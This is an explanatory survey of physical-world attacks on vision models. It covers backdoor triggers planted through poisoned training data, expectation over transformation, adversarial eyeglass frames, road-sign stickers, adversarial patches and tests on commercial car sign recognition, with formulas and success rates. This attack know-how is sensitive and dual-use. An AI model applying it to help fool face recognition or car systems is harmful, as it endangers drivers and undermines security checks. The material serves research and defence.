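# Physically robust poisoning and backdoor attacks on vision models: methods carried over from adversarial examples, and the defences

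## Evasion, poisoning and backdoors, and what a camera changes

A physically robust attack on a vision model still works when its pattern is on a real object and captured by a camera. Researchers first built such attacks against trained models, using stickers, printed patches and eyeglass frames to cause recognition errors. They later applied the same methods to training data and to backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in a model and later activates with a chosen object. The camera matters because far more people can put an object in front of a lens than can edit an image file inside a running system.

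### Classifiers, loss and gradients

An image classifier takes the pixel values of an image and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list. The most probable class becomes the label. An object detector also draws a box around each object it labels. Most systems in this literature are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on millions of adjustable numbers called weights.

Training sets the weights. The developer collects images $x_i$ with labels $y_i$ and picks a loss $\ell$, a number that grows as the network gives less probability to the right label. Training then looks for the weights $\theta$ that make the total loss small:

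$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \sum_i \ell(F_\theta(x_i), y_i)$$

Nobody can solve this exactly for a large network, so the software works in small steps. At each step it computes the gradient, which gives the direction and rate at which the loss changes with each weight, and adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss. An attacker can hold the weights fixed and compute the gradient for the pixels instead, which gives the change to the image that raises or lowers the loss fastest.

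### What each attacker controls

In an evasion attack, the attacker changes an input to a trained model, or an object in front of its camera, so that the model gives a wrong output. The attacker optimises a change $\delta$ to the image, usually by following the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. In a targeted attack, the attacker tries to make the model classify an input from a source class (stop sign) as a chosen target class (speed limit). A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the model and can compute the gradient directly. A black-box attacker can query the model repeatedly, or train a surrogate model and hope that a pattern that fools it also fools the victim's model.

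Data poisoning happens earlier than evasion. The US standards institute NIST (2025) defines it as an attacker controlling a subset of the training data by inserting or modifying samples. In *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) distinguish indiscriminate poisoning, which raises the overall error rate, from targeted poisoning, which makes the model misread a few specific clean images. Here the attacker optimises the training images, which is a nested problem because each candidate set of poisons produces a different trained model, and the attacker cares about that model's mistakes. Gradient matching takes less computation than solving the nested problem directly. It crafts poisons that affect the weights during training much as wrongly labelled target images would.

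A dirty-label poison is mislabelled, so a person who looks through the data can catch it. A clean-label poison has the correct label, and the attacker needs no influence over the labelling. The project page for *Poison Frogs! Targeted Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* gives an example in which an attacker leaves an image on the web, a scraper collects it, and an expert labels it correctly and adds it to the dataset.

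A backdoor is behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Attackers plant it by poisoning the training data or editing the weights. The trigger may be digital, added to the image file after capture, or physical, present in the scene when the camera records it. The attacker wants to optimise the link between trigger and label, which the victim's own training run can do. According to NIST, backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that need control of both training data and test data, because the link has to be planted and the trigger shown later.

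An attacker's control over planting a backdoor depends on how the victim gets the model. A company that outsources training gives the trainer control over the data, the procedure and the final weights. A company that downloads a pre-trained model and adapts it inherits any backdoor in the weights it keeps. A company that trains in-house on scraped or crowdsourced images exposes only the data. Checking accuracy on held-out clean images helps little in any of these cases, because a backdoored model can do well on them. Attackers who know which defence the victim uses can also design an attack against it, called an adaptive attack.

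### The joint loss, and three numbers to ask for

Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, who tested seven worn objects as triggers for face recognition, write the training problem of a dirty-label backdoor as a sum of two losses:

$$\min_\theta \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(F_\theta(x_i), y_i) \;+\; \sum_{j=1}^{m} \ell(F_\theta(x'_j), y_t)$$

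The first sum runs over $n$ clean images with their true labels and keeps ordinary performance high. The second runs over $m$ poisoned images $x'_j$, which contain the trigger and all carry the target label $y_t$. A large network can fit both sets. The formula has no term for the trigger itself, so training reinforces any feature that predicts $y_t$ in the poisoned images. If the attacker took all of them in one room, the wallpaper may become part of the trigger.

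Three measurements describe the outcome:

- **Clean accuracy** is the share of untouched test images that the model labels correctly.
- **Attack success rate** is the share of attacked test images that receive the attacker's chosen label. Its floor is not zero. On face models with ten people and no backdoor, Wenger and colleagues still measured about 10%, which is what ten equally common labels would give.
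- **Poison rate** is the share of training images that are poisoned, $m/(n+m)$ in the notation above. It means little without its base, since a tiny share of the whole dataset can be a large share of the target class.

Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, define the success rate as a probability over test images to which the attacker applies the trigger. This fully specifies the measurement for a digital trigger, but the success rate of a physical trigger also depends on the distances, angles and lighting of the photographs.

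### One stop sign, from paint to prediction

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, split the path of a physical pattern into manufacturing, which turns a file into an object, and re-sampling, which turns the object back into a file. They write the image that reaches the model as

$$x_{adv} = x + \mathcal{R}(\mathcal{M}(\delta), c)$$

where $\delta$ is the pattern as designed, $\mathcal{M}$ is the printer and its material, $\mathcal{R}$ is the camera, and $c$ stands for the conditions on the day. (The plus sign simplifies things, since an opaque sticker replaces the paint under it.) A digital attack skips both functions.

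Suppose someone sticks a printed square 7.5 cm wide on a stop sign 75 cm wide. Printing is the first step that degrades the pattern. Printers reproduce fewer colours than screens show, so early physical attacks used only printable colours and smooth textures, as *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) recounts. Wang and colleagues note that a higher-resolution printer and smoother paper preserve more of the pattern. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports that colour varied between 3D prints of the same file, an error its method also had to model.

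Distance and viewing angle then reduce the detail the camera records. If the sign spans 50 pixels in the frame, the square spans 5, and a stripe 1 cm wide inside it covers two thirds of a pixel, so it blends into its neighbours. At twice the distance, the whole square spans only 2.5 pixels. Viewing the sign from 60 degrees off its axis halves the apparent width again. Sun and shade also shift every colour in the pattern, and a reflection on glossy material can wash part of it out.

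Inside the camera, defocus and motion blur average neighbouring points. The sensor adds noise, and most colour sensors record only one colour at each point, so the camera interpolates the other two. JPEG compression discards fine detail first and often stores colour more coarsely than brightness. *Robust Invisible Hyperlinks in Physical Photographs Based on 3D Rendering Attacks* (2019) simulated blur and reflections but tested noise and compression with a real camera, because both depend on too many interacting conditions to simulate easily.

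Resizing is easy to forget and can do the most harm. Wenger and colleagues took their photographs with a 12-megapixel phone camera, but the images in their dataset are 224 by 224 pixels, or about 0.05 megapixels. Some face models have used images of 47 by 55 pixels. If a face 15 cm wide fills the width of such an image, each pixel covers about 3 mm, more than the thickness of a wire spectacle rim.

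Some subtle patterns survive the chain, though. In *StegaStamp*, Tancik, Mildenhall and Ng (2019) hid data in printed photographs with almost invisible changes and recovered 56 bits, after error correction, from video with varying light, shadow, perspective, occlusion and distance. They trained the encoder and decoder together on simulated printing and photography. Attackers use a similar approach in expectation over transformation (EOT). They choose the range of viewpoints, scales, lighting and camera effects that the attack should survive and give each a probability, which defines a transformation distribution. They then optimise the pattern for its average effect over that distribution instead of for one image.

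### A yellow note and two pairs of glasses

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) studied attacks on a customer who outsources training to a malicious trainer. Their traffic-sign experiment used Faster R-CNN, a standard object detector, and 8,612 images of US signs, classed as stop, speed limit or warning. They pasted a Post-it-sized picture of a yellow square, a bomb or a flower onto training images of stop signs and changed the labels to speed limit. They scaled the picture to the sign but did not tilt it, because the dataset did not record the signs' angles.

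With the trigger added digitally, the three models labelled 90.3%, 94.2% and 93.7% of stop signs as speed limits. Their average accuracy on clean images was 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for a model without a backdoor. These averages make the attack look slightly harder to detect than it was. In the model with the bomb trigger, accuracy on real speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, which a customer who checked each class might have noticed.

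For the physical test, Gu and colleagues stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The model classified the sign as a speed limit with 95% confidence, which is its score for one image and not a success rate. Still, the test showed that a network can learn a trigger from flat pasted squares and respond to a piece of paper outdoors, without anyone modelling the printer or the lens.

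Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, assumed a weaker attacker, who knows neither the model nor the training data and can only add some images to the training set. Their dataset held around 600,000 face images of 1,283 people. With medium-sized glasses added digitally, 57 poisoned images gave a success rate of around 90%. Those images make up roughly 0.01% of the whole dataset, and about 11% of the target class if the target person has the average number of photographs. The percentage of the target class is probably more informative, because Chen and colleagues drew the same number of images per person in each training round.

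The attack was harder with real glasses. Five friends each posed at five angles in the same pair of sunglasses and the same pair of reading glasses, which gave 50 photographs. For each test, the researchers held out one person, used the other four people's 20 photographs with that pair as poisons, and added up to 180 digitally edited ones. They found that the attack needed both real and edited photographs. With the sunglasses, it reached 100% success for two of the five people with 40 poisons, but stayed below 100% for the other three even with 200. It was less successful with the reading glasses, where 80 poisons were enough for it to work on at least one of each person's five photographs (20%).

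Wenger and colleagues later described these results as "mixed", which seems right. Each person's rate is based on five photographs, so it can change only in steps of 20 percentage points. The outcome also depended on the model. One person wearing the reading glasses reached 100% with 20 poisons on VGG-Face, a larger pre-trained network of which the researchers retrained only the last layer. On the smaller network, 200 poisons had not been enough for the same person. The failures are no reason for a defender to feel safe, since an attacker who wants to get through a door can try several angles. But the test does not support a general success rate for worn glasses.

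### A pattern the model already misreads, or one it is taught

An evasion attacker has to find a pattern that an existing model already misclassifies. What that pattern looks like depends on the model, and it is often a fine, oddly coloured texture, the kind of detail that printers and lenses remove first. A backdoor attacker can choose the trigger freely. In *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning*, Gao, Doan and colleagues (2020) compare triggers with universal adversarial patches, which are single evasion patterns that work on many inputs. They point out that a patch depends on the model, while a trigger is arbitrary and usually succeeds more often. Gu, Liu and colleagues, in the 2019 journal version of *BadNets*, draw the same contrast with stickers that other researchers had optimised against a clean sign classifier. Their own attack worked with every sticker pattern they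 tried, although they report only three.

This freedom removes much of the difficulty of working through a camera. The attacker can pick a large, flat, saturated shape that survives blur and shrinking, buy it in a shop, and skip the gradient calculation. One pair of glasses can serve several wearers, whereas earlier evasion attacks on face recognition needed specially made frames for each person. A backdoor attacker can also influence the model that reads the trigger, much as StegaStamp trains the decoder as well as the pattern.

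Backdoor attackers still face other problems. They have to alter the training data or the weights, which an evasion attacker doesn't. The trigger still has to occupy enough pixels after resizing. When Chen and colleagues blended large black-framed glasses faintly into 57 poisoned images, the attack succeeded only 7.25% of the time with the glasses at full visibility. Purple sunglasses, which cover more of the face, passed 90% with the same number of poisoned images. The poisoned images also have to resemble what the camera will record, or the network learns a trigger that exists only in edited files. A common object is a poor trigger if any version of it works, because ordinary passers-by wearing sunglasses, for example, would then expose the backdoor. Chen and colleagues checked for this with different glasses, again as digital edits, and found no false activations.

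Clean-label attacks give the attacker less freedom. Because every poisoned image must keep its correct label, the trigger separates the target class from the others less clearly, and the attacker may have to optimise the poisons against a surrogate model. Methods such as EOT were developed for attackers who could change only the pattern. How much they help a backdoor attacker depends on how varied the poisoned photographs already are and on who assigns the labels.

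## Making attacks on finished models survive printing, viewpoint and light

An evasion attacker cannot influence the model's training, so the pattern itself has to work after being printed and photographed. The first adversarial examples, the altered inputs used in evasion attacks, existed only as image files. In the original *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (a title that Wang, Liu and colleagues later reused), Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) printed adversarial examples and gave the model photographs of the prints.

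### Why the first patterns faded

Kurakin and colleagues printed altered images on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone, and gave the cropped photographs to Inception v3, a classifier trained on the large ImageNet photograph collection. Their simplest attack, the fast method, moves every pixel by the same amount $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss:

$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\,\ell(F_\theta(x), y)\big)$$

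Their iterative methods take many smaller steps and recompute the gradient at each one. The strongest pushes the image towards the class with the lowest score.

With $\epsilon = 16$ on a pixel scale of 0 to 255, the model correctly labelled only 1% of these least-likely-class images from the digital files, but 60% from photographs of them. It scored 71.1% on photographs of the unaltered images, so photographing the images removed most of the attack's effect. The cruder fast method held up better, with accuracy of about 36% on both files and photographs, compared with 79.8% on photographs of unaltered images.

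Kurakin and colleagues measured the loss with a destruction rate, the share of successful adversarial images that the model classifies correctly after they are printed and photographed. It was 12.5% for the fast method and 72.2% for the iterative least-likely-class method. They think iterative methods make such finely coordinated changes to pixels that small disturbances undo the effect. When they kept only images that the model misclassified with at least 80% confidence, the rate for the least-likely-class method rose to 87.5%, so high confidence on the digital image is a poor guide to whether an attack survives printing. In simulated tests, changes in brightness and contrast destroyed few adversarial examples, while blur, noise and JPEG compression destroyed up to 80–90% of the iterative ones.

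In the experiments above, the camera pointed almost straight at the page. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) varied the distance in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*. They printed altered stop signs on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. At 0.5 metres, the detector YOLO found 29% of the signs altered by the iterative method and 65% of the clean ones. At 1.5 metres it found 27% and 28%, so the attack had no visible effect, but this is weak evidence because YOLO also missed most of the clean signs.

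Lu and colleagues also found that a coarser pattern, which they had built with the fast method against a sign classifier, worked better from further away. The detection rate was 70% of the clean rate at 0.5 metres and only 23% at 1.5 metres. Each pattern therefore has a distance at which it works best, and a car approaching a sign passes through that distance quickly. They asked whether anyone could build a pattern that works under most viewing conditions. *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017) reports that by December three of the four had fooled two standard detectors with physical objects, though they needed large perturbations.

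### Expectation over transformation

The ordinary targeted attack looks for an image $x'$ near the original $x$ that makes the target class $y_t$ as probable as possible:

$$\max_{x'} \; \log P(y_t \mid x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x' - x\|_p < \epsilon, \;\; x' \in [0,1]^d$$

The last condition keeps the $d$ pixel values valid. A model behind a camera receives $t(x')$ instead, where the transformation $t$ stands for the whole path from printer to camera. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues put $t$ inside the optimisation. The attacker chooses a transformation distribution $T$ and solves

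$$\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[\log P(y_t \mid t(x'))\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[d(t(x'), t(x))\big] < \epsilon$$

The limit on visibility now also applies to the expected perceived distance between the two pictures after the transformation. A change on the underside of an object, which is not visible from any camera position in $T$, therefore does not count towards the limit. Measuring distance this way also makes the method usable for solid objects, where $x$ is a surface texture and $t(x)$ is a picture of the object with that texture.

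Enforcing the limit exactly would take a complicated correction at every step, so Athalye and colleagues replace it with a price $\lambda$ on visible change. This is the Lagrangian form of the problem:

$$\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\Big[\log P(y_t \mid t(x')) - \lambda\,\big\|\mathrm{LAB}(t(x')) - \mathrm{LAB}(t(x))\big\|_2\Big]$$

LAB is a colour space in which pairs of colours the same distance apart look roughly equally different to a person. Raising $\lambda$ makes the pattern subtler but the attack weaker.

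Nobody can compute the expectation exactly, but an estimate is enough. Because $T$ does not depend on $x'$, the gradient of the average equals the average of the gradients. If $J_t(x')$ is the bracketed quantity for one transformation, then

$$\nabla_{x'}\,\mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}[J_t(x')] \;\approx\; \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} \nabla_{x'} J_{t_i}(x'), \qquad t_i \sim T$$

At each step the program draws $B$ new transformations, applies them, averages the gradients, moves $x'$ a little in that direction and clips it to valid pixel values. Drawing new transformations each time prevents the pattern from fitting only one fixed set of views.

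Each transformation has to be differentiable. For a flat print, rotating, scaling and brightening the image all have the form $Ax + b$. For a 3D object with fixed pose, lighting and distance, every pixel in the picture is a weighted sum of texture pixels plus a constant, so the picture is $Mx + b$, where $x$ is now the texture. The matrix $M$ records which parts of the texture land where, and $b$ holds the background. By the chain rule, the gradient for the texture is $M^\top$ times the gradient for the picture. A texture pixel on the hidden side of the object has only zeros in its column of $M$, so its gradient from that view is zero. Standard rendering software already computes where each part of the texture lands, and Athalye and colleagues modified a renderer to return these coordinates. Since every new pose needs a new $M$ and $b$, they reused up to 80% of each batch of 40 views to save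 time.

A case with two equally likely views shows what the average rewards. Suppose one pattern gives the target class a probability of 0.99 from the front and 0.05 from the side, while another gives 0.85 and 0.80:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(\ln 0.99 + \ln 0.05) \approx -1.50 \qquad\qquad \tfrac{1}{2}(\ln 0.85 + \ln 0.80) \approx -0.19$$

The second pattern scores higher, so EOT moves towards it, even though an attacker who tested only from the front would pick the first. The logarithm heavily penalises near-total failures. The result also depends on the weights, as the first pattern would score higher if the front view made up more than about 95% of the distribution. An attacker who guesses wrongly about where the camera will be can therefore end up with the wrong pattern.

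### The turtle and the baseball

Athalye and colleagues tested EOT on Inception v3 with randomly chosen target classes. For flat images, they used 1,000 ImageNet photographs and allowed rotation of up to 22.5 degrees either way, rescaling by a factor of 0.9 to 1.4, shifts, slight changes in brightness and added noise. Over 1,000 random transformations of each image, the classifier chose the target class 96.4% of the time on average. For simulated 3D objects, they made 200 textures from ten 3D models with 20 targets each, and the average fell to 83.4%. Success rates varied widely between textures, with a long tail that did much worse.

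They then 3D-printed two altered objects in colour, a turtle and a baseball, and photographed each 100 times from many sides. The model labelled the turtle a rifle in 82 photographs, something else wrong in 16, and a turtle in 2. It labelled the baseball an espresso in 59, something else wrong in 31, and a baseball in 10. It labelled unaltered prints of both correctly every time. Many of the misses were close to the target label. After rifle, the turtle's most common label was revolver.

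These results showed that such objects can exist. They are weaker evidence of robustness to changes in distance, which had defeated the printed stop signs. The distribution for the physical objects covered every rotation and a fourfold range of brightness, but camera distance varied only from 2.5 to 3.0 units. EOT offers no guarantee outside the chosen distribution, and a test of two objects, photographed by someone walking around them, cannot establish a general success rate.

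An attacker could choose a much wider distribution, but the pattern would have to be more visible. If the pattern must work in every view in $T$, adding views can only rule out patterns that qualified before, so the smallest perturbation that works can never shrink. EOT optimises the average over views and doesn't require success in every one, but the same trade-off applies. A fine stripe that helps at one distance may blur away or even favour the true class at another, and its contributions to the averaged gradient then cancel, leaving broad shapes and strong colours. Athalye and colleagues found that resisting rotation alone takes less perturbation than resisting rotation, shifts and rescaling together. At the extreme, no pattern survives a transformation that replaces every pixel with a random value.

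Under narrow conditions, near-invisible patterns can survive being printed and photographed. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* used the same setup as Kurakin and colleagues, with printed squares, near-frontal photographs and careful cropping, and changed pixels by between 2 and 16 out of 255. The attack calculated its loss from the model's predictions on real photographs of the printouts, and in many settings accuracy fell to zero. The same images worked poorly as digital files, because the optimisation had fitted them to that printer and camera. An attacker on a road also cannot count on a cropped, frontal view.

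### Printable colours and smooth shapes

A year before EOT, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues attacked face recognition with printed eyeglass frames in *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016). They first spread changes over the whole face, which fooled the model every time when the images were supplied as digital files. These changes averaged 1.7 units per pixel, while printing and scanning a pattern introduced an average error of 22.9. So the researchers gave up on invisible changes and put large ones on the frames, which cover about 6.5% of the image.

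To impersonate a target $y_t$, the attacker looks for one pattern $r$ that works on a whole set $X$ of photographs of the wearer:

$$\min_r \; \sum_{x \in X} \ell(F_\theta(x + r), y_t) \;+\; \kappa_1\,TV(r) \;+\; \kappa_2\,NPS(r)$$

The sum serves a similar purpose to the average in EOT, but it is taken over real photographs instead of simulated ones. The program also shifted the eyeglass frames by up to three pixels and rotated them by up to four degrees at each step, because glasses move on a face. The constants $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_2$ weight the other two terms.

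Total variation measures how sharply neighbouring pixels differ:

$$TV(r) = \sum_{i,j} \sqrt{(r_{i,j} - r_{i+1,j})^2 + (r_{i,j} - r_{i,j+1})^2}$$

A row of ten pixels that alternates between black and white has nine jumps, while a row of five black pixels followed by five white ones has one. Penalising the jumps favours patches large enough for a camera to resolve and makes the frames look less strange.

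The non-printability score deals with colour. Sharif and colleagues printed a palette, photographed it, and reduced the colours they got back to a set $P$ of 30. The score for a pixel colour $\hat p$ is

$$NPS(\hat p) = \prod_{p \in P} |\hat p - p|$$

and the score of the pattern is the sum over its pixels. Because this is a product, it drops to zero as soon as the colour matches any one printable colour. Athalye and colleagues instead included random colour errors in $T$, to cover the variation between their 3D prints.

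Three of the researchers wore the frames, which cost about 22 cents each to print. They avoided recognition in at least 80% of photographs, although one of them needed larger frames to do so against one of the two networks. Impersonating a randomly chosen person was less reliable. Four of the six attempts succeeded in 88% to 100% of photographs, and the other two in about 16%. When the researchers also required the model's confidence to pass a threshold, the success rates of those two fell to zero, and one of the other four dropped from 88% to 48%. The wearers kept neutral expressions and stood at a fixed distance in a windowless room, conditions closer to those at an access gate than on a street.

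### Stickers on road signs

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, brought several of these ideas together for road signs, where distance and angle change all the time. Their method, Robust Physical Perturbations, minimises

$$\lambda\,\|M_x \cdot \delta\|_p \;+\; NPS \;+\; \mathbb{E}_{x_i \sim X^V}\,\ell\big(F_\theta(x_i + T_i(M_x \cdot \delta)),\, y_t\big)$$

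The mask $M_x$, which is unrelated to the rendering matrix above, has ones where stickers may go and zeros everywhere else. The images $x_i$ include both synthetic variations and real photographs of signs at different distances, angles and light levels, because Eykholt and colleagues doubted that simulation alone captures every physical effect. The function $T_i$ aligns the pattern with the sign in each photograph, so the stickers rotate with the sign.

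To place the mask, they first optimised over the whole sign with a penalty that favours few changed pixels. The changes gathered in the areas where the classifier was most vulnerable. They then drew the mask over those areas, in shapes that look like graffiti, and optimised again.

Black and white stickers on a real stop sign made their classifier for US signs label it "speed limit 45" from all 15 test positions and in 84.8% of the frames they sampled from a car driving towards the sign. A second classifier, trained mostly on German signs, made the targeted error from 80% of positions and in 87.5% of frames. To exclude ordinary errors, they counted an attack only where the model classified a clean sign correctly from the same position.

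The test conditions still favoured the attack. Eykholt and colleagues had full knowledge of the models and cropped each sign from the picture by hand. When they cropped semi-randomly, targeted success fell to 70% and 60%. They tested the steepest angle, 60 degrees, only from 5 feet away, and beyond 20 feet they tested only from straight ahead. Some of the margins were also narrow. From 5 feet and 45 degrees, the first classifier gave "speed limit 45" a score of 0.37 and "stop" 0.31.

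### A patch for any scene

The frames and the stickers each suit a particular face or sign. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, removed this restriction by averaging over scenes as well as transformations:

$$\hat p = \arg\max_p \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim X,\; t \sim T,\; l \sim L}\big[\log P(y_t \mid A(p, x, l, t))\big]$$

The operator $A$ applies the transformation $t$ to the patch $p$ and pastes the result into image $x$ at location $l$. Because the background changes, the patch cannot depend on it, and an attacker can print and share the patch without knowing where it will be used. The attack limits the patch's area but not its visibility. Brown and colleagues suggest that the patch works because a classifier must choose one label for a picture containing several things, and learns to label the most salient one. The patch is more salient to the network than any real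 object, and it produced the label "toaster" more reliably than a pasted picture of a real toaster did.

In their demonstration, a classifier labelled a photograph of a banana on a table as a banana with 97% confidence. When a printed patch was placed beside the banana, it labelled the image as a toaster with 99% confidence. The demonstration used only one scene and a model that the patch was trained on. The patch had some effect on a phone app that the researchers had not trained against, but only when it filled a large part of the image. They had not included a printability term, which may explain part of the gap.

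### Planning for the worst view

EOT optimises an average over views, so it can favour a pattern that works poorly in one of them. Suppose one pattern gives the target class a probability of 0.99 in nine views out of ten and 0.30 in the tenth, while another gives it 0.80 in all ten. EOT favours the first because its mean log-probability is higher, at about −0.13 against −0.22. An attacker who expects the camera to be in the tenth position would want the second.

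Miao, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Isometric 3D Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, proposed maxima over transformation (MaxOT), which searches for the transformations that do the attack most harm and optimises against those:

$$\min_{x'} \; \max_{T^* \subset T} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \in T^*}\big[\ell(F_\theta(t(x')), y_t)\big]$$

The inner search looks for a varied set $T^*$ of bad views, because a single view found by following the gradient may be the worst only among nearby views. Bayesian optimisation chooses each new starting point based on the results so far.

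Miao and colleagues 3D-printed and rescanned 50 objects made with each method. MaxOT succeeded 80.12% of the time and EOT 72.36%. MaxOT had a similar advantage in simulation on three models. These models classify point clouds, which are sets of 3D points from a scanner, and the attack changes an object's shape instead of its colours. It is unknown whether the gain carries over to cameras, because the test didn't involve light, lenses or printed colour. Worst-case search also depends heavily on the range $T$ that the attacker chooses. If $T$ includes a view from which no pattern can work, the optimisation may concentrate on that view.

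### From laboratory classifiers to cars on sale

Most of these tests used models that the researchers could inspect. An attacker cannot inspect a car's sign-recognition system, so the attack depends on patterns that transfer from a surrogate model. Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, expected under 5% of patterns to transfer, so they screened candidates before printing any. They showed about 1,500 altered speed-limit signs on a television, photographed them from different positions, and tested the photographs on a classifier they had not used to make the signs. About 100 passed, and they chose from these by hand.

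On a test track, around 40% of the printed signs fooled the car's system, and those that worked did so on almost every lap. The signs had already been heavily selected, so 40% is not the chance that a newly made sign will work. The 40% figure also includes cases where the system froze for about a minute, which is a real disruption but not a targeted misreading.

Later tests on more vehicles were much less favourable to the attacker. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried published attacks on four vehicle models from popular US brands. They mainly tested hiding attacks, which use stickers to stop the system from detecting a real sign. Of 30 combinations of attack, surrogate model, sign and vehicle, 28 had no effect. The overall success rate was 6.67%, against an average of 51.6% in the original papers. The researchers'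 versions of the attacks did about as well as the originals, or better, on the original academic models, so poor reproduction does not explain the gap. An attack did work every time against certain functions of certain cars.

Wang, Xie and colleagues trace part of the gap to spatial memorisation. Once a commercial system detects a sign, it keeps the sign's type and position in memory until the car has passed it. A hiding attack must therefore succeed at every moment when the system could detect the sign, while an appearing attack, which makes the system detect a sign that isn't there, needs to succeed only once. If there are ten such moments and they are independent, a hiding attack that works with 90% probability each time succeeds overall with probability $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%. An appearing attack that works with only 10% probability each time succeeds overall with probability $1 - 0.9^{10}$,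 or about 65%. Real video frames are not independent, but appearing attacks still have the advantage. When Wang, Xie and colleagues rescored earlier hiding attacks to allow for memorisation, some with reported success rates of roughly 50% to 90% dropped to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker had full knowledge of the model.

Appearing attacks on cars have done far better. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced DiffSign, which uses a text-to-image model to make images that look like logos or graffiti to people but that recognition systems classify as traffic signs. DiffSign's success rate averaged 83.3% across different distances, angles, light levels and signs, and reached 97% with two types of sign on the commercial systems of two leading car brands. The generated images also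 needed fewer rounds of EOT than patterns built pixel by pixel, perhaps because large, recognisable shapes already hold up fairly well when photographed.

This result is consistent with the 6.67%. Ma and colleagues created false signs, whereas Wang, Xie and colleagues mostly tried to hide real ones. The memory that protects a car from hiding attacks makes a false sign persist. Two systems are also too few to predict how a third would behave.

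Attacks on academic sign classifiers still face the older limits. *The Outline of Deception* (2025), which puts patches along the edges of signs, reports that success falls with distance, in a test that again used A4 prints much smaller than real signs. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) found that turning a stop sign into a speed-limit sign was the hardest change it attempted, probably because the two look so different. A high published success rate against a classifier is therefore weak evidence about a particular car until someone has tested the whole system, and a car that detects signs despite attempts to hide them may still respond to false ones.

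## Training a backdoor or a poison to survive transformations

An evasion attacker can use expectation over transformation (EOT) only to shape the adversarial pattern. Attackers who can influence training can use it in two other ways. They can train a model on many views of a fixed trigger, which has produced backdoors that respond to photographed objects. They can also optimise poisoned images so that they still affect training after the victim's software crops and flips them. The most literal example of the second use involves only digital images.

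### Where the expectation goes

| Attack | What the attacker optimises | What stays fixed | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | the pattern $\delta$ | the weights $\theta$ | $\min_\delta \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}[\ell(F_\theta(t(x+\delta)), y_t)]$ |
| Backdoor | the weights $\theta$ | the trigger | $\min_\theta \sum_i \ell(F_\theta(x_i), y_i) + \sum_j \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}[\ell(F_\theta(t(x'_j)), y_t)]$ |
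| Poison crafting | the change $\delta_i$ to each training image | surrogate weights $\phi$, during each update of $\delta_i$ | $\min_{\delta_i} \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}[L_\phi(t(x_i+\delta_i), y_i)]$ |

The evasion objective is the one from the previous section, written as a loss to minimise and without the limit on visible change. The backdoor objective is the joint loss of a dirty-label backdoor, except that the loss on each poisoned image $x'_j$ is averaged over the transformation distribution $T$. In the poisoning objective, $L_\phi$ is a crafting loss, calculated on a surrogate model, that is low when the poisoned image would affect training as the attacker wants. Gradient matching uses a loss of this kind and can average it over the victim's image processing in the same way.

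Moving the expectation from pixel optimization to model training lets the attacker use more kinds of transformation. Evasion and poison crafting need the gradient with respect to the pixels, which passes through $t$, so $t$ has to be differentiable. A backdoor attacker needs the gradient only for the weights, so $t$ can be anything that produces an image, including a real printer and camera. Photographing a trigger from many positions and training on the photos is therefore a form of EOT with real samples.

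An evasion pattern becomes more visible when it has to survive a wider range of transformations, but a backdoor trigger can stay as it is, because a large network can learn to respond to many different views of it. The attacker instead has to supply more poisoned images or use up more of the network's capacity.

### How little a static trigger tolerates

Many early backdoors used a static trigger, which has the same appearance and position in training and test images. In *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020) measured how much such a trigger can change before the backdoor stops working. They put a black and grey square of 3 by 3 pixels on a quarter of the training images in CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32 by 32 pixel photographs in ten classes. As in BadNets, they gave these images the target label.

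The attack succeeded 100% of the time when the square was in its usual place, but less than 50% of the time when the researchers moved it two or three pixels in the test images. Darkening the grey pixels also reduced success sharply, while brightening them made no difference. Three pixels is less than a tenth of the image's width, and holding the camera slightly differently could easily shift a trigger that far.

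Pasquini and Böhme (2020), in *Trembling triggers*, found similar limits in a face-recognition model that other researchers had backdoored and released. The model distinguishes 2,622 people, and its square trigger worked on about 89% of images when the trigger looked the same as in training. Success generally fell when they moved the trigger or covered part of it. Shrinking the trigger reduced success much more than enlarging it, which is a problem for an attacker who ends up further from the camera than planned. Sharpening or softening the trigger had almost no effect.

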